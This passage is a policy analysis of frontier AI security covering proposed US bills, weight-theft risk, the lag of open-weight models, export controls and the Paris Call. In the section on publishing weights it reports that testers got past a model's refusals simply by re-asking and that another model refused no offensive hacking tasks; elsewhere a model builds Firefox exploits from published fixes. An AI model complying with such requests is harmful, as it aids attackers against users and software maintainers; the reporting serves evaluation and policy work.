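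The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Its July version required independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which now relies on independent organisations to verify what companies do. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so they might have little to hold a company to beyond its own plan.

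Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, also relies on independent organisations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Developers would at least follow a procedure set out in law instead of an unpublished framework.

The SAFE AI Act draft would give the government the closest access to AI companies. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. It does not mention model weights. Testing before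 internal use would have covered the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in only if the law counted an evaluation as internal use.

Embedded evaluators could work without moving the weights, but finding enough of them would be difficult. If CAISI assigned all of its roughly 30 staff to five companies, each company would get about six. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier federal blueprint, warned that a testing requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. It also suggested that, with about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

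The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act draft would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If it became law in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so any not passed by early January 2027 will need to be reintroduced.

### Outdated rules, small firms and government files

The chemical programme's old guidance supports the common objection that rules keep outdated practices in place. Encryption is an even better example, because a law that had named a particular method a few years ago might have obliged companies to keep using one that the NSA told operators to replace in December 2026. Rules that specify which attacker to stop should last longer than rules that name a technique, and the EU's code combines the two by letting companies substitute better measures. But the regulator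 then has to judge whether the substitute is good enough, which takes more skill than checking measures against a list.

Thresholds based on computing power go out of date too. If the computing needed for a given performance still halves every eight months, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about an eighth as many in two years, well below California's threshold. SB 53 provides for annual advice on updating its definitions, but they change only if the legislature acts. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting federal agencies set and revise standards themselves. This seems better for technical details, as long as the agency has enough staff to keep the standards up to date.

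Small firms have a stronger complaint about cost. Mitch and colleagues report that security rules deter some small businesses from defence work, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, and that small healthcare providers struggled to complete their risk assessments. SB 53 avoids most of these problems by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. However, revenue doesn't determine whether a model is worth stealing, and a thief may prefer a small company with an excellent model and few security staff. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepts that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. It would be better to set duties by what a model can do and help small developers pay for protection, for example with shared secure data centres.

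Security specialists also worry that companies will learn to pass audits instead of stopping attackers. One told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules can treat security as a "check-the-box" exercise. In the payment card industry, researchers found that some of the scanning tools used to check businesses missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses still got certificates. The remedy is to test defences directly, for example by having a team spend a month trying to steal a dummy file the size of a model's weights. This would uncover weaknesses that can't be found by reading signed policies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked the Senate in September for compulsory, independent audits, but an independent auditor who reads only policies would miss the same weaknesses.

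Security plans kept in government files can be exposed to hackers. In January 2024, hackers got into the online system that CISA had used for the chemical programme. The system still held facilities' security plans and lists of their weak points, although the law behind the programme had expired six months earlier. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken the data, but warned facilities that the hackers might have seen it.

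California reduces this risk by letting developers remove security details from what they publish and by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. These measures protect the details from the public more than from hackers. In the EU, the AI Office receives unredacted frameworks from the code's signatories. A regulator could avoid holding most of this material by sending inspectors to read it on the developer's premises and keeping only their conclusions and the deadlines for repairs. Evaluators embedded under the SAFE AI Act draft could work this way from the start because they would already be on site.

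## Developers outside the arrangements: open-weight models, China and the Paris Call

American laws and promises do little to constrain Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which publish the weights of models only months behind the best American ones. If anyone can download a comparable model, a thief has much less reason to steal one, and good security at OpenAI or Anthropic achieves less. The size of this effect depends mainly on how far the downloadable models lag behind the best American ones.

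### How far behind the downloadable models are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was about three months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

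Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at the same stage, and Moonshot had planned to publish those weights at the end of July. If it did so, and no better open-weight model appeared in between, the lag had grown to about 190 days by early November before it fell to 64. Because the lag depends so much on the date of measurement, an average is a better guide. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average of four months since January 2026.

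The gap in hacking ability seems to be wider. Epoch AI combines cybersecurity results into a single score and finds when the best closed model had the score that the best open-weight model has now. On 16 October, it put the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

British testers got a similar result by comparing individual models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the testers estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but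 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

These figures are rough. RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls the data on the lag "proof-challenged". Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Epoch AI's October estimate, so the gap in hacking ability may have narrowed since. But Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap wider.

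It is also unclear whether open-weight models are catching up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks, measured by how long people take, that models can complete half the time. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight models. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. AISI also found that the gap in hacking has narrowed from the six to ten months it was through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag has risen from three months in October 2025 to four. Catching up also probably gets harder as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to learn from the leaders, including through distillation.

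### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Restricted release adds to this time. Anthropic's first partners had access to Mythos Preview from 7 April 2026. By Raschka's figures, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, it scored higher overall than Fable 5, the public model in the same class as Mythos Preview. The partners therefore had up to 30 weeks before anyone could download a model with that level of general ability, and perhaps longer before anyone could download one with similar hacking ability.

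To illustrate how much the extra weeks could help, suppose an organisation repairs half its remaining serious flaws every two months. About 35% would be left after three months and about 9% after seven. A large software company might manage that pace, but most of the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned in the spring had apparently repaired almost nothing after several weeks. Extra time would help them little unless somebody also supplied programmers.

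Repairs can also help attackers. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before users receive the update, and an attacker can work back from a fix to the flaw. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases. It produced working exploits that needed a single click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each, about the budget that RAND's scale gives its weakest class of attacker. Defenders therefore have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it, and restrictions on American models will not do that.

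*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the cybersecurity newsletter Risky Business, argues that progress in open-weight models has made it pointless to debate who may use Mythos. It appeared in the week that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. The newsletter is right that restricting Mythos cannot keep similar abilities from attackers for good, but the debate still matters if the restriction gives defenders even a few months to repair widely used software.

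The same reasoning applies to theft. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights in June would have had the model, without its filters, about five months before a comparable one was free to download. By December the theft would have gained them much less. A developer should therefore concentrate its most expensive protection on its newest models, and can relax it once an equally dangerous model is public. The EU's code of practice already works roughly this way, since it exempts models less capable than one that anyone can download.

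### Where export controls can act

A government can forbid a company to send unpublished weights abroad, as it can with missile blueprints. It can also control the chips needed to train and run large models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The weights themselves are no longer a chokepoint. Chips still are to some extent, because running a model as large as Kimi K3 takes a lot of expensive hardware, although an attacker can rent it.

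The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive instead restricted access to models that stay on their developer's servers. Khawam describes its legal form as a licence requirement for exporting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The weights were not transferred, and it is not obvious that answering a foreigner's question amounts to exporting a model.

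The directive took effect quickly because Anthropic still controlled the models. If the department had sent the same order to a company that had already published its weights, the company could have closed its own service and deleted its own files, but every other copy would have kept working.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that such interventions may lead other countries to rely more on open-weight models, because allied users have seen that they can lose an American model overnight. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. RUSI gives no figures for how many customers left because of the directive, and many would choose open-weight models for their price alone. Still, an American control could easily do more harm than good if it moves customers to models that nobody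 can switch off.

Washington has also considered restricting the publication of model weights. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, set out the arguments for and against in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Restrictions might make it harder to adapt models for biological weapons, or for rival countries to build on American work. But investment and researchers might move elsewhere, courts might treat publishing weights as protected speech, and the risks would remain if other countries did not follow. NTIA recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting publication at that time. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban again in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. NTIA's point about other countries is more persuasive now than in 2024 because the best open-weight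 models are now Chinese.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which makes it almost the reverse of the American directive. It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

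Even under simplified licensing, if the final rules require approval before a company publishes a powerful model, Beijing would have a chance to stop a dangerous release before it became too late. It could also use that power to keep the best models for Chinese companies, and it is unclear from the draft which purpose would take priority.

Axios reports that the American testing framework covers only closed models, which excludes most of the leading Chinese ones. The framework also depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. A Chinese developer with no federal contracts has little reason to want it, and officials could not easily make that developer wait 30 days. Leaving Chinese models out is therefore understandable, but it means that the framework delays only American developers and that American officials usually get to examine a Chinese model when everyone else does.

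### The case for publishing weights

People who publish and use open-weight models mostly care about things other than hacking. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. Mozilla argues that these users own their models. They didn't have to ask a company's permission, and no company can raise the price or withdraw the product.

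Openness also helps research and defence. NTIA noted that published weights let many more people study how models work and how to make them safer, and one of AISI's teams depends on such weights. A hospital or bank can run a model on its own machines to search its software for flaws, without sending the code to an outside company. After June 2026, foreign defenders have another reason to prefer a local copy, because neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department can switch it off.

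Open-weight models also compete on price. AISI found that, on hacking tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. If only a few American companies could offer such models, they could charge more and decide who got access. Mozilla compares this with the early web, when one company tried to control the browser everyone used to reach it.

A model with published weights can still be partly closed. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Users can run and change these models, but they cannot fully check how the developer made them.

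Nobody can take a published model away, which attracts legitimate users but also makes misuse harder to stop. Like a leaked model, a published one keeps only its trained refusals, and these may be weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's testers, who got past the refusals by asking again. Low prices also help attackers. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

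Closed models do not prevent misuse either. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercial model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Anthropic could see the requests and close the accounts, which Z.ai cannot do when someone runs GLM-5.2 on a private machine.

The case for publication seems stronger for most models, because the benefits are large and an attacker gains little over what is already available. It is weaker for a model that is much better at hacking than earlier models or could help someone produce a pathogen. Such a model might still be safe to publish later, once defenders have had time to prepare, but a developer cannot undo publishing it too early. In 2024, NTIA described a staged release of this kind, in which a developer gradually widens access as it learns about the risks.

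### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call, the broadest attempt so far to bring companies and governments from several countries into one arrangement. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the French government's copy. The list of signatories changed almost at once. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and ten companies, and stated that the text was still open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but listed nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The UK prime minister had joined the call, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron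 of France* (2026).

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Neither published list includes a Chinese developer. The signatories therefore exclude the countries that host nearly all the leading developers and the companies behind the best open-weight models.

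Hugging Face's signature may matter more than the company's size suggests, because many people download open-weight models from its site, where Qwen is the most popular family. It could ask for test results before hosting a very capable model, or remove one that proved dangerous. These measures would not stop a determined attacker, as the spread of LLaMA showed, but they would slow casual copying.

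Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks. They also agreed to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Including internal use is helpful because the White House's framework may not cover it. However, the shutdown promise doesn't cover published copies, which are outside the developers' control. On open weights, the developers only acknowledged that people may remove safeguards and that it is important to address this risk without losing the benefits of openness.

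The language on alerts is weaker still. The signatories said they were committed to information sharing and early warning, but for serious incidents they only recognised the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration gives companies no contact or deadline for reporting a theft. It also does not mention theft of weights, though a serious cyber incident could presumably include it.

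The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared risk limits. It also has no deadlines or penalties. The signatories' most practical commitment is to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. They can start without Washington or Beijing. If they do publish these results, a country without its own testing institute could compare a Chinese open-weight model with an American closed one before deciding which to use.

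### What rival states could still tell each other

The United States and China accuse each other of theft and protectionism, so a broad agreement on AI security looks unlikely. However, rivals have reached narrower agreements before. In 1971, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each side benefited from the other's warnings without having to trust its intentions.

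A similar promise to report stolen models would be hard to keep. An American developer that lost its weights would often suspect a Chinese agency, and warning Beijing would then alert the suspected thief. It might also reveal how American intelligence learned of the theft. A warning would make more sense when the evidence pointed to a criminal gang that could attack both countries. The victim could share a hash of the stolen file, which would identify exact copies without revealing the weights. Even a small change to the file would change the hash, so this would catch only distributors who didn't bother to alter the file.

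Warnings about dangerous open-weight models look more promising. If tests found that a Chinese model gave real help in making a pathogen, people in China would be in danger too. Beijing would have reason to suspect an American warning, since American companies would gain from a rival's bad publicity. But anyone with the weights can repeat a test, so a third country could check the result. The governments would have to share the details of biological tests privately, because publishing them might help people who want to make a pathogen.

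A warning is much more useful before a developer publishes the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights for the end of the month, which left about two weeks in which it could still have decided to withhold them. Foreign testers could use a gap like this to try the model through the developer's own service, without holding the weights. Two weeks is short for a serious study of biological risk, so the first norm to seek may be a longer gap, perhaps two months, for models that make a large jump in ability. Moonshot would lose some of the attention that comes with fast publication, and would probably agree only if its Chinese competitors also waited.
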